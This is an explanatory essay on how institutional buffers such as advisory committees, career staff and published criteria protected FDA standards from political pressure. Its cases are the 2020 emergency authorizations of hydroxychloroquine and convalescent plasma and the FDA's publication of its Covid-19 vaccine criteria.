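# Institutional buffers that protect regulatory standards from political pressure

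## What regulatory buffers are and how to tell whether one worked

Many governments leave it to a specialised agency to decide whether a medicine, an aircraft or a reactor is fit for use. The agency's standard is the evidence it requires for approval, which it states before the decision comes up. Political leaders sometimes want a product approved sooner than the evidence allows. An institutional buffer is an arrangement that makes it harder or politically riskier for them to lower the standard in a particular decision. Examples include a panel of outside experts that votes in public and a law that limits the grounds on which a minister can dismiss an official.

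Political pressure is an attempt by elected leaders or people acting for them to get a particular decision on grounds other than the evidence. It can be a phone call, a hostile speech, a dismissal or a threat to a budget. Much political influence falls outside that definition. Legislatures write the statutes that agencies apply and set their budgets, and Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021) argue in *Assessing COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* that an agency must, and arguably should, respond to the priorities of elected officials. A legislature that openly changes a standard for all future products is doing its job. Buffers address the narrower problem of a leader who wants one product allowed through without meeting a standard that remains in force.

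Career staff are civil servants who keep their posts when governments change. Political appointees owe their posts to the elected leadership, which can usually remove them at will. At the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs and vaccines, career scientists review the data, while the commissioner who heads the agency is a political appointee whom the president picks and, since 1988, the Senate must confirm. The post can be unstable. In November 2026 the White House withdrew its nominee when Republican senators wavered in their support, according to Scripps News' *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support* (2026). Two weeks later Sara Brenner became the next acting commissioner, the third person to lead the agency that year, according to *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026).

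### Why leaders press agencies in emergencies

An emergency gives politicians more reason to want a quick approval and to control what experts say. Koppl, Pronin and colleagues (2025) studied how six governments took scientific advice during Covid-19 in *Bespoke science*. In their account, leaders in such a crisis have to act without knowing what will work, so they want freedom to change course. They also want scientists' backing, which makes a policy look legitimate and gives them someone to blame if it fails. The theory assumes that politicians mainly want re-election, but a leader who sincerely believes that a drug will save lives has just as much reason to push for its approval.

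Pressure can also come from the public. Parasidis and colleagues recall that after two Americans took an experimental treatment for Ebola and survived in 2014, there was worldwide demand for unproven drugs and pressure to abandon clinical trials. Six years later, doctors still did not know whether some of the other experimental treatments helped or harmed patients. American law adds to the difficulty because it requires less evidence in an emergency and leaves more to judgement.

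### How the FDA decides

The FDA has two main routes to market for a new drug or vaccine. One, full approval, requires "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" to show safety, and "substantial evidence" of effectiveness. In practice, the maker needs a clear-cut demonstration from adequately controlled clinical trials (Baylor and Goodman, 2022, *Vaccine Preparedness for the Next Influenza Pandemic*).

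An emergency use authorization (EUA) is temporary permission to use an unapproved product, or an approved product for an unapproved purpose. Before the FDA can issue one, the health secretary must declare that circumstances justify emergency use. The agency must then reach four conclusions, which Congress set out in the U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies*:

- The threat named in the declaration can cause a serious or life-threatening disease.
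- The scientific evidence, taken as a whole, gives reasonable grounds for thinking that the product may work.
- It is also reasonable to believe that the known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks.
- No adequate, approved and available alternative exists.

An emergency use authorization (EUA) requires only a reasonable belief that a drug may work, a much lower standard than the "substantial evidence" needed for full approval. The statute requires data from controlled trials to be considered only "if available", and it sets no minimum number of patients. In *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017), FDA told companies that it would judge potential effectiveness case by case. It can require stronger evidence for a vaccine meant for millions of healthy people than for a drug meant for dying patients, and it may refuse an EUA even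 when a product meets every condition. Congress also declared these decisions "committed to agency discretion", which generally keeps American courts from second-guessing them. The agency's one remaining firm duty is to publish each authorization promptly and explain its reasons. Parasidis and colleagues count more than 400 EUAs for Covid-19 products in about thirteen months.

The EUA began as a political response to a federal court ruling that stopped the Pentagon from vaccinating troops against anthrax without their consent. The court ruled this way because the vaccine was approved for infection through the skin, while the Pentagon was worried about airborne anthrax. Congress created the EUA in the Project BioShield Act of 2004, and the first one allowed the vaccination programme to resume. Whether or not that outcome was right, Congress changed the rule publicly, and the change applied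 to later products as well as the anthrax vaccine.

### Who signs, and who can overrule

On paper, nearly all of the FDA's power belongs to the health secretary, who has delegated it to the commissioner under FDA's *Delegations of Authority to the Commissioner of Food and Drugs* (2023). The commissioner has delegated much of it to other officials. Under FDA's *General Redelegations of Authority from the Commissioner to Other Officers* (2025), the officials who may grant or deny an EUA are the chief scientist and the heads of the centres for vaccines and other biological products, drugs, devices and veterinary medicine, along with most of their deputies. FDA's *Issuance and Revocation of Licenses* (2010) extends the power to license a vaccine, or fully approve it, to the director and deputy director of the vaccines office, who rank lower still.

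These signatures protect the standard less than they seem to. The commissioner keeps every power he or she delegates, and so can sign, or decline to sign, in a subordinate's place. The health secretary outranks the commissioner, and the law directs the secretary to carry out the drug statute "through the Commissioner", according to Mondaq's *Who makes agency decisions*. In December 2011, Secretary Kathleen Sebelius used that authority to stop the FDA from allowing girls under 17 to buy Plan B One-Step, an emergency contraceptive, without a prescription. No health secretary had publicly overruled the agency before, according to *Overruling the Food and Drug Administration* (Crovetto, 2012).

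The HHS secretary holds a separate power over the FDA's general regulations. In September 2020, the secretary took back all of the agency's rule-making authority. HHS's *Food and Drug Administration; Delegation of Authority* (2021) restored it a year later but still reserved the secretary's right to approve many rules. Neither step changed who could approve a product.

The FDA's independence is therefore a custom. Parasidis and colleagues contrast it with the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which is independent by law. To explain why the custom lasted, they draw on the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who traces much of the FDA's power to its reputation for protecting the public and following the science. A leader who overrules the agency breaks no law but weakens that reputation, which makes the public less willing to take the product.

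### What an advisory committee is

An advisory committee is a panel of outside experts that gives an agency non-binding advice, usually in public. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs most committees that advise the US government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, each committee needs a charter stating its mission and duties, which the agency must file with the relevant committees of Congress, and must give notice of its meetings and generally hold them in the open. Unless another statute gives a committee more power, it is "advisory only", in the words of *What is FACA?*, a guide from the General Services Administration, which oversees the system. The responsible official makes the decision and can go against the committee's vote. The U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* exempts committees that advise the Central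 Intelligence Agency from the Act.

An advisory committee's independence depends heavily on who picks its members. Under FDA (2011) guidance on delegation, the health secretary kept the power to create committees and appoint their members. By 2025 the FDA's chief scientist and the head of its committee office could appoint members and also terminate committees. Under both arrangements, the government chooses the advisers who are supposed to restrain it. Koppl and colleagues argue that a committee created for a crisis is easier to control than a standing body, because leaders can select its members, narrow its brief and dissolve it when it becomes inconvenient. By that reasoning, a standing panel whose members were appointed before the dispute began is the better buffer.

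### Five kinds of buffer

Five arrangements recur in accounts of agencies that held out:

- Outside advisers put an expert opinion on the record, and a leader who wants a different answer has to contradict it.
- Career staff review the data, write the memoranda and often hold the signature.
- Published criteria and data let anyone compare the evidence with what the agency had asked for.
- Industry promises commit companies not to seek approval until their evidence reaches a stated level.
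- Press scrutiny brings private pressure, and quiet departures from the standard, to public notice.

A buffer can work by blocking a decision, by fixing the standard in advance, or by exposing a departure from it. Career staff can block a decision when the official responsible for signing it refuses, but only until someone else is given that authority. Companies can block one by not applying, and this may be the strongest block, since an agency cannot easily authorize a product whose maker withholds the data. But a promise by companies not to apply does not completely rule out an emergency use authorization, because the FDA's 2017 guidance anticipated that many requests would come from government departments.

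Publishing criteria sets the standard before anyone knows which products will meet it. This doesn't prevent later exceptions, but it makes them recognizable. A reporter or adviser who wants to expose an agency for lowering its standard needs to show what the standard was, and the EUA test alone is too loose for that.

Baylor and Goodman, both former senior FDA vaccine officials, have proposed reforms of several of these kinds. They suggest requiring public committee votes on major emergency decisions and publication of the evidence behind them. They would also consider giving the commissioner a fixed term that outlasts one presidential cycle, which would make removal harder. Staff could report undue pressure to an independent ombudsman, much as pilots report near misses, and officials who violated whistleblower protections would face consequences.

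### A simple model of the leader's choice

A small inequality helps to show how these arrangements fit together. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured its terms. A leader lowers the standard if

G > p × C + R

where G is the political gain from an early approval, p is the chance of exposure, C is what exposure would cost the leader, and R is the cost of overruling or removing the people in the way.

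In an invented example, a leader gains 10 by lowering a standard, loses 16 if exposed and loses 4 by overruling people. If the chance of exposure is one half, the expected loss is 0.5 × 16 + 4 = 12. That exceeds the gain, so the leader leaves the standard alone. If the decision has fewer witnesses and the chance of exposure falls to one fifth, the expected loss drops to 0.2 × 16 + 4 = 7.2 and the leader lowers the standard, even though the staff are as stubborn as before and the scandal would be as large. With these numbers, the tipping point is a 37.5 per cent chance of exposure. At one fifth, the loss from overruling people would have to rise from 4 to at least 6.8 to protect the standard, so an agency that works out of public view needs much better protection for its staff.

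In real cases, R and p are not really separate, because dismissing a respected scientist is itself news. Exposure can also do the leader almost no political harm, if the leader's supporters think the agency is too slow and would applaud the exception. Publicity then protects very little, and only a buffer that can block the exception will work.

### Four conditions for saying that a buffer worked

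An agency that made a sound decision under pressure did not necessarily owe it to a buffer. The claim needs four things to be true:

1. A standard existed before the decision.
2. Documents or testimony show that leaders applied pressure.
3. The decision followed the standard.
4. The buffer, and not some other cause, explains why it did.

Many cases fail the third condition, some under pressure to approve a product and others under pressure to block one. Members of Congress once pressed the FDA to clear a patch for knee injuries, and Parasidis and colleagues cite the agency's admission in 2009 that its managers had overruled the scientific reviewers. In 2005, six years before the Sebelius decision, Commissioner Lester Crawford blocked the sale of Plan B without a prescription, against the advice of both his reviewers and the advisory committee. Neither buffer stopped him, although the head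 of the FDA's Office of Women's Health made the departure from the standard public by resigning in protest. *Health Officials' Plan B Debacle Comes Back to Haunt Regulatory Process* (Gaffney, 2014) reports that in 2014 a senator asked health officials to overturn the FDA's approval of a painkiller that critics called dangerous. Blocking a product that has passed the test departs from the standard as much as approving one that has failed, and it harms the people who go without the product.

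The fourth condition is the hardest to show. An agency may wait for trial results simply because it has nothing to approve until they arrive, or the leader may lose interest. Several buffers usually operate at once, and the fullest accounts of why resistance succeeded often come from the officials who resisted. The conditions can also exclude the best buffers, because a buffer strong enough to discourage anyone from applying pressure leaves no pressure on record and so may never meet the second condition. Koppl and colleagues concede a related weakness in their own study, which is that comparing very different countries that ended up with the same kind of committee helps identify a possible cause but does little to prove it.

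Better evidence comes from timing, from records of a leader giving up and naming the obstacle, and especially from pairs of decisions that differ in little except the buffer. The FDA made nearly such a pair of decisions in 2020. Under the same president, it issued emergency use authorizations for hydroxychloroquine and convalescent plasma, then held Covid-19 vaccines to criteria it had published.

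## Hydroxychloroquine and convalescent plasma in 2020

Hydroxychloroquine is an old malaria drug that doctors also prescribe for lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. On 19 March 2020, within a week of declaring Covid-19 a national emergency, President Trump said at a press conference that it "could be a game changer", with FDA Commissioner Stephen Hahn beside him. Two days later he wrote on Twitter that it should "be put in use IMMEDIATELY". On 28 March the FDA authorized it and chloroquine, a closely related drug, for emergency use. Much of the information about what happened inside the administration comes from a 2022 report by the Democratic-led House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. The report is openly hostile to the Trump White House, but it quotes emails and text messages at length and draws on a long interview with Hahn.

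### What the FDA knew in March

The evidence, which FDA listed in a memorandum the following June, was thin. It consisted of laboratory tests in which the drugs acted against the virus, a brief report on 100 Chinese patients with an unspecified comparison group, and a French survey of 20 patients whose virus levels fell over six days. None of it came from a randomized trial, which assigns treatment by chance so that any later difference between the groups probably comes from the treatment.

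The agency reasoned that reducing the amount of virus would probably help patients recover, and that the drugs' risks were known from their long use against malaria. Doctors were already prescribing the drugs widely, and patients who took them for other diseases were having trouble getting them. The authorization covered only hospital patients who could not join a clinical trial.

### Rick Bright's complaint

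The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the federal office that funds and buys emergency drugs and vaccines, requested the authorization. Its director was Rick Bright, a career vaccine scientist. On 5 May he filed a whistleblower complaint alleging that his superiors had wanted far wider use than the FDA authorized. Courthouse News reported that, according to Bright, the health department's top lawyer had told him four days after the "game changer" remark to set up a scheme in which patients would type their symptoms into an app instead of seeing a doctor. Bright also said that the administration wanted to "flood" New York and New Jersey with the drug, according to the Associated Press (2020).

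On 20 April the department moved Bright to what he called a "less impactful position" at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, according to Michigan Public (2020). Bright said he was moved because of his resistance over hydroxychloroquine. That may not be the only reason, since his 89-page complaint also describes years of conflict with his superior, Robert Kadlec, over contracts for well-connected companies, as BioPharma Dive noted.

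Bright's lawyers had also planned to complain to the department's inspector general, but dropped the idea after Trump fired the inspector general, according to The Intercept (2020). That left the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates reprisals against federal employees. Within days, his lawyers said the office had found sufficient evidence of retaliation, according to *Watchdog says vaccine chief whistleblower may have been retaliated against* (Faulders and Rubin, 2020). The health department settled with him fifteen months later, according to *OSC Announces Settlement Agreement Between HHS and Former BARDA Director* (U.S. Office of Special Counsel, 2021). His complaint put the alleged pressure on the public record while the authorization was still in force, but the legal remedy came long after the dispute over the drug had ended.

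### The trial results and the June revocation

Doubts had surfaced inside the FDA by mid-April, when Amy Abernethy, Hahn's principal deputy, texted him about a study suggesting that chloroquine might be unsafe. On 24 April the agency warned the public about heart rhythm problems and advised against using hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine outside hospitals and trials, but it left the authorization in place.

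In May, FDA pharmacologists reexamined the laboratory papers behind the March decision and found a basic flaw. The papers had compared drug levels in lung tissue with the level that stopped the virus in a dish, but that second level was measured in the fluid around the cells. A corrected comparison showed that the authorized doses were far too low to act against the virus, and that doses high enough to do so would have been toxic. The agency could in principle have made this calculation in March.

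The decisive evidence came from RECOVERY, a British trial of several treatments run by Oxford University. On 5 June its investigators stopped giving patients hydroxychloroquine. Of the 1,542 patients assigned to the drug, 25.7 per cent had died within 28 days, against 23.5 per cent of the 3,132 who received usual care. Chance could explain the small excess of deaths, but the investigators said that the data ruled out any meaningful reduction in mortality. Ten days later BARDA asked the FDA to revoke the authorization, and the agency's chief scientist did so the same day, 79 days after it was issued.

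The government learned very little from the authorization itself. By late May, the national stockpile had sent out about 2.4 million courses of hydroxychloroquine, and the authorization made doctors responsible for reporting their patients' outcomes. The FDA had outcomes for only 1,763 people and had no comparison group.

The pressure continued after the revocation. Emails published by the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis show that Steven Hatfill, a volunteer adviser working under the president's trade adviser Peter Navarro, drafted a new application and chose Henry Ford Health System, a Detroit hospital group, to submit it. He told his contact there never to mention his name together with the White House. Hahn told investigators that Navarro's pressure on him was inappropriate. The FDA nevertheless refused the application in August.

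Later that month a sympathetic senator reported that nobody in the administration wanted anything to do with hydroxychloroquine except the president, Navarro and the chief of staff. Even Kadlec, a political appointee, told investigators that it was "a dead issue to me" once the FDA had revoked the authorization. The agency had authorized the drug in March with almost no evidence, but in August, under the same law and the same president, it could cite a large trial when it refused to do so again.

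### The Mayo Clinic plasma programme

Convalescent plasma is the liquid part of blood from people who have recovered from an infection. It contains their antibodies, and doctors have tried it against other diseases for more than a century. Hahn told the subcommittee that the FDA had struggled to persuade academic researchers to run randomized trials of it for Covid-19. In April the agency instead set up an expanded access programme with the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, to give the unapproved treatment to patients who could not join a trial. The programme enrolled more than 100,000 people before it stopped taking patients in August, according to FDA (2021).

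Everyone in the programme was meant to get plasma, so there was no untreated group. Researchers could only compare patients who happened to receive plasma rich in antibodies with those whose plasma contained fewer. The original plan also did not specify how to measure effectiveness.

By the end of July the FDA was preparing to authorize plasma in about the second week of August. According to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, NIH director Francis Collins and Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, objected that the data on effectiveness were insufficient. The FDA paused to gather more data. Trump reportedly told Collins "you doctors are killing me!" and demanded an authorization by Friday 21 August, three days before the Republican convention opened. When that deadline passed, he accused the "deep state" at the FDA of stalling. Hahn called Trump that afternoon,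 and the FDA issued the authorization on Sunday 23 August.

The record is stronger evidence that the White House hurried the FDA's decision on convalescent plasma than that it reversed one. Much of the timing was political, but the FDA had been ready to authorize plasma before the NIH objected, and on the Friday, FDA staff had told Hahn to expect a further analysis by Sunday.

### How 35 per cent became 35 lives

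On the evening before the authorization, Peter Marks, the career official who ran the FDA's centre for vaccines and other biological products, emailed Hahn the results of that analysis. He reported "a 35% improvement in survival" after seven days among patients who received antibody-rich plasma. These patients were all under 80, not on a breathing tube, and treated within three days of diagnosis. Marks did not state explicitly in the email that the comparison was with patients who had received weaker plasma. Hahn told his staff that he liked the figure, and a press aide advised him to "phrase it in real language". The next day, Hahn said at the White House that, if the data held up, plasma would have saved 35 of every 100 people sick with Covid-19.

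The death rates show how far off this was. The figure of 35 per cent does not appear directly in the FDA's decision memo, as Pink Sheet's *Analyzing the Evidence For The Convalescent Plasma EUA* pointed out. But FDA's *Clinical Memorandum* does give seven-day death rates for the same kind of patient and for a broader group:

| Patients | Died, weaker plasma | Died, stronger plasma | Fewer deaths per 100 | Relative reduction |
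|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not on a breathing tube | 14% | 11% | 3 | 21% |
| Also under 80 and treated within 72 hours of diagnosis | 11.3% | 6.3% | 5 | 44% |

A relative reduction is a share of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred. If 11.3 of every 100 patients die and a treatment cuts deaths by 35 per cent, it saves 0.35 × 11.3, or about 4 people. It could save 35 only if all 100 would have died without it. Marks's wording contributed to the error, because deaths had fallen by about a third, but survival in the second group had risen by less than 6 per cent, from 88.7 to 93.7 per cent.

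Even the claim of four or five lives was weakly supported. Analysts had picked out the second group after seeing the data, and with enough ways to divide up patients, some group will usually show a benefit by chance. Across all patients, stronger plasma made no difference to seven-day survival. The comparison also could not show that plasma was better than no plasma, since the weaker plasma might have done nothing or even some harm. At the same press conference, Trump said plasma had been "proven to reduce mortality by 35 percent", a claim that left out all of these limits.

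Outside scientists attacked the claim at once. Eric Topol, a prominent American cardiologist, wrote Hahn an open letter calling it a blatant misrepresentation. Hahn apologised on Twitter the next day without clearing the apology through the usual channels. An adviser at the health department insisted that Hahn had nothing to correct, and the department soon told the FDA to cancel its contract with the consultant who had advised Hahn to apologise. Neither Trump nor Health Secretary Alex Azar corrected his own statement.

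### What later trials of plasma found

On 1 September the COVID-19 Treatment Guidelines Panel, a group of experts convened by the NIH, concluded that there were too few data to recommend for or against plasma. *The COVID-19 Treatment Guidelines Panel's Statement on the Emergency Use Authorization* (2020) also advised doctors not to treat plasma as standard care.

The clearest evidence again came from RECOVERY, a British trial. Between May 2020 and January 2021 it randomly assigned 11,558 hospital patients to antibody-rich plasma or usual care, and 24 per cent of each group died within 28 days, according to *Convalescent plasma in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)*. The trial settled the question for most hospital patients with about a ninth as many people as the Mayo programme had enrolled.

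Convalescent plasma seemed to help some people. In a small trial of older patients with mild symptoms, 16 per cent of those treated within 72 hours developed severe respiratory disease, compared with 31 per cent on placebo, according to *A Review of Treatment and Prevention of Coronavirus Disease 2019*. *Efficacy of COVID-19 Convalescent Plasma Based on Antibody Concentration* describes a larger trial in emergency departments that found no such benefit. Studies of patients with weakened immune systems suggest fewer deaths with plasma, although *COVID-19 Convalescent Plasma for the Treatment of Immunocompromised Patients* rates that evidence as low in quality.

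The FDA gradually narrowed the authorization. In February 2021, it excluded weaker plasma and limited the rest to patients early in their illness or with impaired immunity (Mezher, 2021, *FDA narrows convalescent plasma EUA*). In December 2021, it restricted plasma to people with suppressed immune systems. It did not revoke the authorization until August 2025, and did so because a fully licensed version existed for the same patients (FDA, 2025).

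### The FDA's defence

The FDA maintained that it had followed the law both times, because an EUA requires so little evidence. The staff reviewer who assessed plasma concluded that it met the legal test but said randomized trials were still necessary. Marks later argued that the bar for emergency treatments can vary and conceded that the plasma authorization "could have been done better", according to Pink Sheet.

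Legally, the defence is hard to fault. Plasma looked reasonably safe, had a plausible mechanism and had no approved alternative. The case for hydroxychloroquine was weaker because it relied partly on a misreading of laboratory data, but the statute does not require the agency to be right. The test is so loose that it is hard to show the FDA lowered its standard in either case, and it gave staff very little basis for refusing when the president wanted the treatments authorised.

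### Which buffers were present

The FDA had not published criteria for how much evidence it would want for either treatment. The plasma reviewer cited only the agency's general guidance on emergency authorizations. The FDA's memoranda on the two products describe staff reviews and mention no meeting of an outside advisory committee. Industry could not hold back an application either, because the government submitted both, through BARDA for hydroxychloroquine and Kadlec's office for plasma.

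Career staff were involved in both cases, but they did not all agree. FDA reviewers supported plasma while NIH scientists opposed it. The NIH had no power to stop the FDA, and its objections caused a delay of less than two weeks. Staff helped reverse the March decision on hydroxychloroquine, and their work in May is one reason the FDA could act within ten days of the British result.

Public criticism came quickly in both cases but had very different effects. Medical experts condemned the hydroxychloroquine decision from the start (Wechsler, 2020, *FDA Seeks to Restore Credibility with EUA Revocation for HCQ*), but the authorization stood until the trial results arrived. With plasma, criticism forced Hahn to correct a false number within a day, but the authorization remained unchanged for more than five months. Outsiders could show that the number was wrong with simple arithmetic, whereas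 it took a British trial with thousands of patients to show that each treatment did not work.

The damage to the FDA's reputation alarmed people inside and outside the agency. Wechsler reported that drug company leaders called for full trial data and greater use of advisory committees before any vaccine decision. Marks and seven other senior FDA officials warned in an article that if the agency lost the public's trust, people would be afraid to use the products it regulates.

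## The FDA's publication of its vaccine criteria in October 2020

President Trump wanted a Covid-19 vaccine before the election on 3 November 2020. He told supporters that one might come "before a special date", according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. The FDA had the same commissioner and the same loose emergency law as when it authorized hydroxychloroquine and convalescent plasma. This time, before any company applied, it wrote down the evidence it wanted. It published the list while the White House was still blocking it, and followed it when the first application arrived.

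### The June guidance and Marks's threat to resign

In June the FDA told companies that, for full approval, a Covid-19 vaccine had to be at least 50 per cent effective against a placebo in a large trial. The June document, reprinted in FDA's *Development, authorization and licensure of vaccines to prevent COVID-19* (2020), was much vaguer about emergency use. The FDA warned that authorizing a vaccine before the big trials finished could make it harder to find out whether the vaccine worked, and otherwise promised to judge products case by case.

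Hahn later testified that the FDA settled on two months of follow-up during the summer and told manufacturers informally while they were designing their trials. If he remembered correctly, the companies knew about the rule well before the public did.

On 14 August a working group of officials, drug company executives and academics held a conference call about vaccines. Some of them feared an "October surprise", in which the administration would rush out a vaccine just before the election. Marks, the head of the FDA's vaccine centre, told the group he would resign if the government pushed through a vaccine without enough evidence. Levine and Taylor (2020) reported the remark a week later in *Top FDA official says would resign*, and Marks confirmed it. He said nobody had pressured him so far, and that he would object just as strongly if someone delayed a vaccine that worked.

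Marks could not have stopped an authorization by resigning, because his superiors could have gone ahead without him. But he had told the public in advance how to interpret his resignation, which made bypassing him much more politically damaging for the White House. He never had to carry out the threat and stayed at the FDA until 2025.

### The directors' article and the health secretary's memo

In early September a small team in the FDA's vaccines office drafted criteria for emergency use. Staff worried that a company would submit early results before enough data had accumulated, according to *How the F.D.A. Stood Up to the President* (Kaplan, LaFraniere and colleagues, 2020). Albert Bourla, Pfizer's chief executive, had repeatedly suggested that his company might have results by late October. Drug companies and medical groups were also privately asking the FDA what an emergency authorization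 would require.

Marks and seven other career directors published their warning about public trust in USA Today on 10 September. *Following the Science to Protect Public Health* (Cavazzoni, Marks et al., 2020) argued that the agency serves the public best when career staff "are the decision-makers", but named neither the president nor any vaccine. The signatories directed the work of more than 17,000 employees, and signing together made it harder to punish any one director. Hahn endorsed the article on Twitter and said later that day that new vaccine guidelines were coming.

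Five days later Health Secretary Alex Azar used a memo to take back the FDA's power to issue rules. The timing alarmed people, and KFF Health News' *Azar Bars FDA, CDC From Issuing Rules, Escalating Fears Of Political Meddling* (2020) relayed a New York Times report that called the move a "power grab". The health department replied that the memo would not affect decisions on drugs and vaccines, although former FDA officials still had questions, according to FDAnews' *HHS Says Azar Memo Won’t Impact FDA Decisions on Drugs, Vaccines*. The department was probably right about the memo's legal effect. HHS later recounted that the memo covered rules that would normally require public notice and comment, and the vaccine criteria were guidance, meaning recommendations without legal force. Azar's office could delay the criteria without the memo and was already questioning them.

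### The White House hold

From about mid-September, Hahn and his colleagues had several meetings and calls with Azar and two of his aides about the draft. The aides asked about its scientific rationale and its effect on the timeline. On 21 September the FDA sent the text to Paul Mango, one of the aides, who was expected to "take a quick look and clear", according to text messages obtained by the subcommittee. Staff hoped to publish two days later, when Hahn was due to testify in the Senate.

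On 22 September the Washington Post reported that the FDA would soon issue a tough new standard. The next day Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, called Hahn out of a coronavirus task force meeting. He said the White House would not approve the guidance and that Hahn should drop it, according to two officials who spoke to Kaplan and colleagues. That evening Trump told reporters that the plan sounded like "a political move" and that the White House "may or may not approve it".

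Meadows asked for a detailed justification. The FDA supplied more data but received no reply, according to The Washington Post's *White House clears Food and Drug Administration coronavirus vaccine standards*. Officials also suggested changes to the text, which Hahn refused, partly because he thought reporters would find out and public confidence would fall further. Stars and Stripes (2022) reported that he later testified, "I totally supported the science and the clinical data behind it."

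On 29 September, Marks wrote to Hahn that the ambiguity was causing more problems than either decision would, and proposed that they settle by the end of the day whether the guidance was still going ahead. The same day, seven former FDA commissioners publicly accused the administration of undermining the agency, according to The Washington Post's *Seven former FDA commissioners accuse Trump administration of undermining the agency* (2020).

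### How the criteria came out on 6 October

In August, the FDA scheduled a public meeting of its outside panel on vaccines, the Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee (VRBPAC), for 22 October. Agencies send such panels briefing papers and post them online, usually a few days before the meeting.

Staff put a condensed version of the blocked guidance in an appendix to these papers. They reordered the paragraphs, gave it a new title, and presented it as a summary of advice that companies had already received. Kaplan and colleagues report that staff chose this route because it seemed likely to attract less attention. Marks sent a draft of the appendix to a colleague on 29 September.

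On 5 October the New York Times and Politico reported that the White House had blocked the guidance. The FDA posted the briefing papers the next morning, sixteen days before the meeting. It gave the White House about an hour's notice and did not ask permission. Hahn testified that he contacted the White House himself to say the papers were coming.

Bourla wrote on Twitter that morning that Pfizer had never discussed the guidelines with the White House and never would. Later that day Meadows called Hahn to say that the formal guidance had been cleared, and the FDA posted it within hours. Mezher (2020) noted in *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* that the guidance's sections on safety, effectiveness and manufacturing largely matched the appendix. That night Trump called the new rules "just another political hit job" in a post that tagged Hahn.

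Nobody has documented why the White House gave in so quickly. An administration official told Kaplan and colleagues that Meadows had only worried that changing the guidance during the trials might confuse manufacturers. A simpler explanation is that once the criteria were public, continuing to block the formal version would have brought more bad press without restoring the FDA's freedom to be lenient.

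### What the criteria required

FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020) asked for evidence from at least one well-designed Phase 3 trial, the large final stage of testing in people. The main requirements were:

- The vaccine's estimated efficacy had to be at least 50 per cent, and the lower end of the statistical margin around that estimate had to be above 30 per cent.
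- Participants needed a median of at least two months' follow-up after their last dose.
- Well over 3,000 vaccinated people needed at least a month's follow-up for serious side effects.
- The placebo group should generally include at least five severe cases of Covid-19.
- Detailed manufacturing data had to reach the agency at least a month before the application.

The FDA also expected to hold a public VRBPAC meeting on each vaccine before authorizing it, and expected companies to continue their trials afterwards.

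Efficacy is the proportion of cases that a vaccine prevents, or 1 minus the ratio of the risk of disease among vaccinated people to the risk among people on placebo. In a hypothetical trial with two groups of equal size, 20 cases among the vaccinated and 40 on placebo give an efficacy of 50 per cent. But with so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 14 to 71 per cent, and the vaccine fails the FDA's test. With 60 cases against 120, the estimate is still 50 per cent, but the interval narrows to about 32 to 63 per cent and the vaccine just passes. The FDA's minimum for the lower end of the interval therefore stopped a company from winning authorization with a lucky early result.

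The requirement for severe cases addressed a concern from earlier animal studies, in which some experimental vaccines against related coronaviruses had made the disease worse when the animals later caught the virus. A trial with no severe cases in either group could not show whether its vaccine did the same.

These criteria were far more specific than the emergency statute, which sets no minimum efficacy or length of follow-up. The guidance was expressly non-binding, so the FDA could not be sued for departing from it. But it gave outsiders published criteria to compare a decision with, which they had lacked for hydroxychloroquine and plasma.

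### Why two months meant after the election

A median is a middle value, so half of the participants had to be at least two months past their last dose. Pfizer was the only company that could realistically apply before the election. It began its main trial in late July and gave two doses three weeks apart.

For half of the participants to have two months of follow-up by the election on 3 November, they needed their second dose by 3 September and their first by 13 August. Pfizer would have had to enrol half of its trial in little more than two weeks. By the company's estimate, reported in Roll Call's *FDA releases high coronavirus vaccine standards despite White House resistance*, it took until the third week of September to reach 30,000 people.

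Even that schedule leaves the FDA no time to review the application. Marks expected a review to take weeks, and Pfizer's eventually took three. Allowing three weeks for review moves the deadline for those first doses to 23 July, around when the trial opened.

Counting forward gives a rough date for the earliest application. BioPharma Dive reported that Pfizer had enrolled 36,576 people by early October and that about 28,000 of them had received their second dose. The estimates below assume that enrolment began on 27 July and rose steadily to 30,000 by 20 September.

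| Participants counted | Middle participant's second dose | Two months later | Seven weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 36,576 enrolled | 20 September | 20 November | 8 November |
| The 28,000 with both doses | 12 September | 12 November | 31 October |

Pfizer applied on 20 November, which matches the first row exactly. The match is partly luck, because enrolment was uneven and continued after early October. The last column is included because Marks said on 5 October that a median of seven weeks would not "be an issue". Even with a seven-week median and the more generous way of counting, Pfizer could not have applied until three days before the election.

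### The case against waiting

A senior official told the Associated Press that the White House had argued there was "no clinical or medical reason" for the two-month rule, according to WHYY's *FDA discloses vaccine guidelines blocked by White House*. That was wrong, because the FDA had given several reasons. But the exact length was a judgement. The World Health Organization proposed more follow-up than the FDA did, and Marks was prepared to accept less than two months.

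A better objection is that waiting leads to more deaths. Once a trial has shown that a vaccine works, each further day of follow-up leaves people exposed to a disease that the vaccine could have prevented. This harm was serious in the autumn of 2020, when the American death toll rose from about 200,000 in late September to more than 290,000 by 11 December, or roughly 1,100 deaths a day.

The harm from the rule depends on how long it delayed the vaccine and how many doses were ready. Pfizer announced its first efficacy result on 9 November and applied eleven days later, so the direct delay was at most about eleven days. The total delay could have been longer if Pfizer took more time over its first analysis because it knew it could not apply before mid-November.

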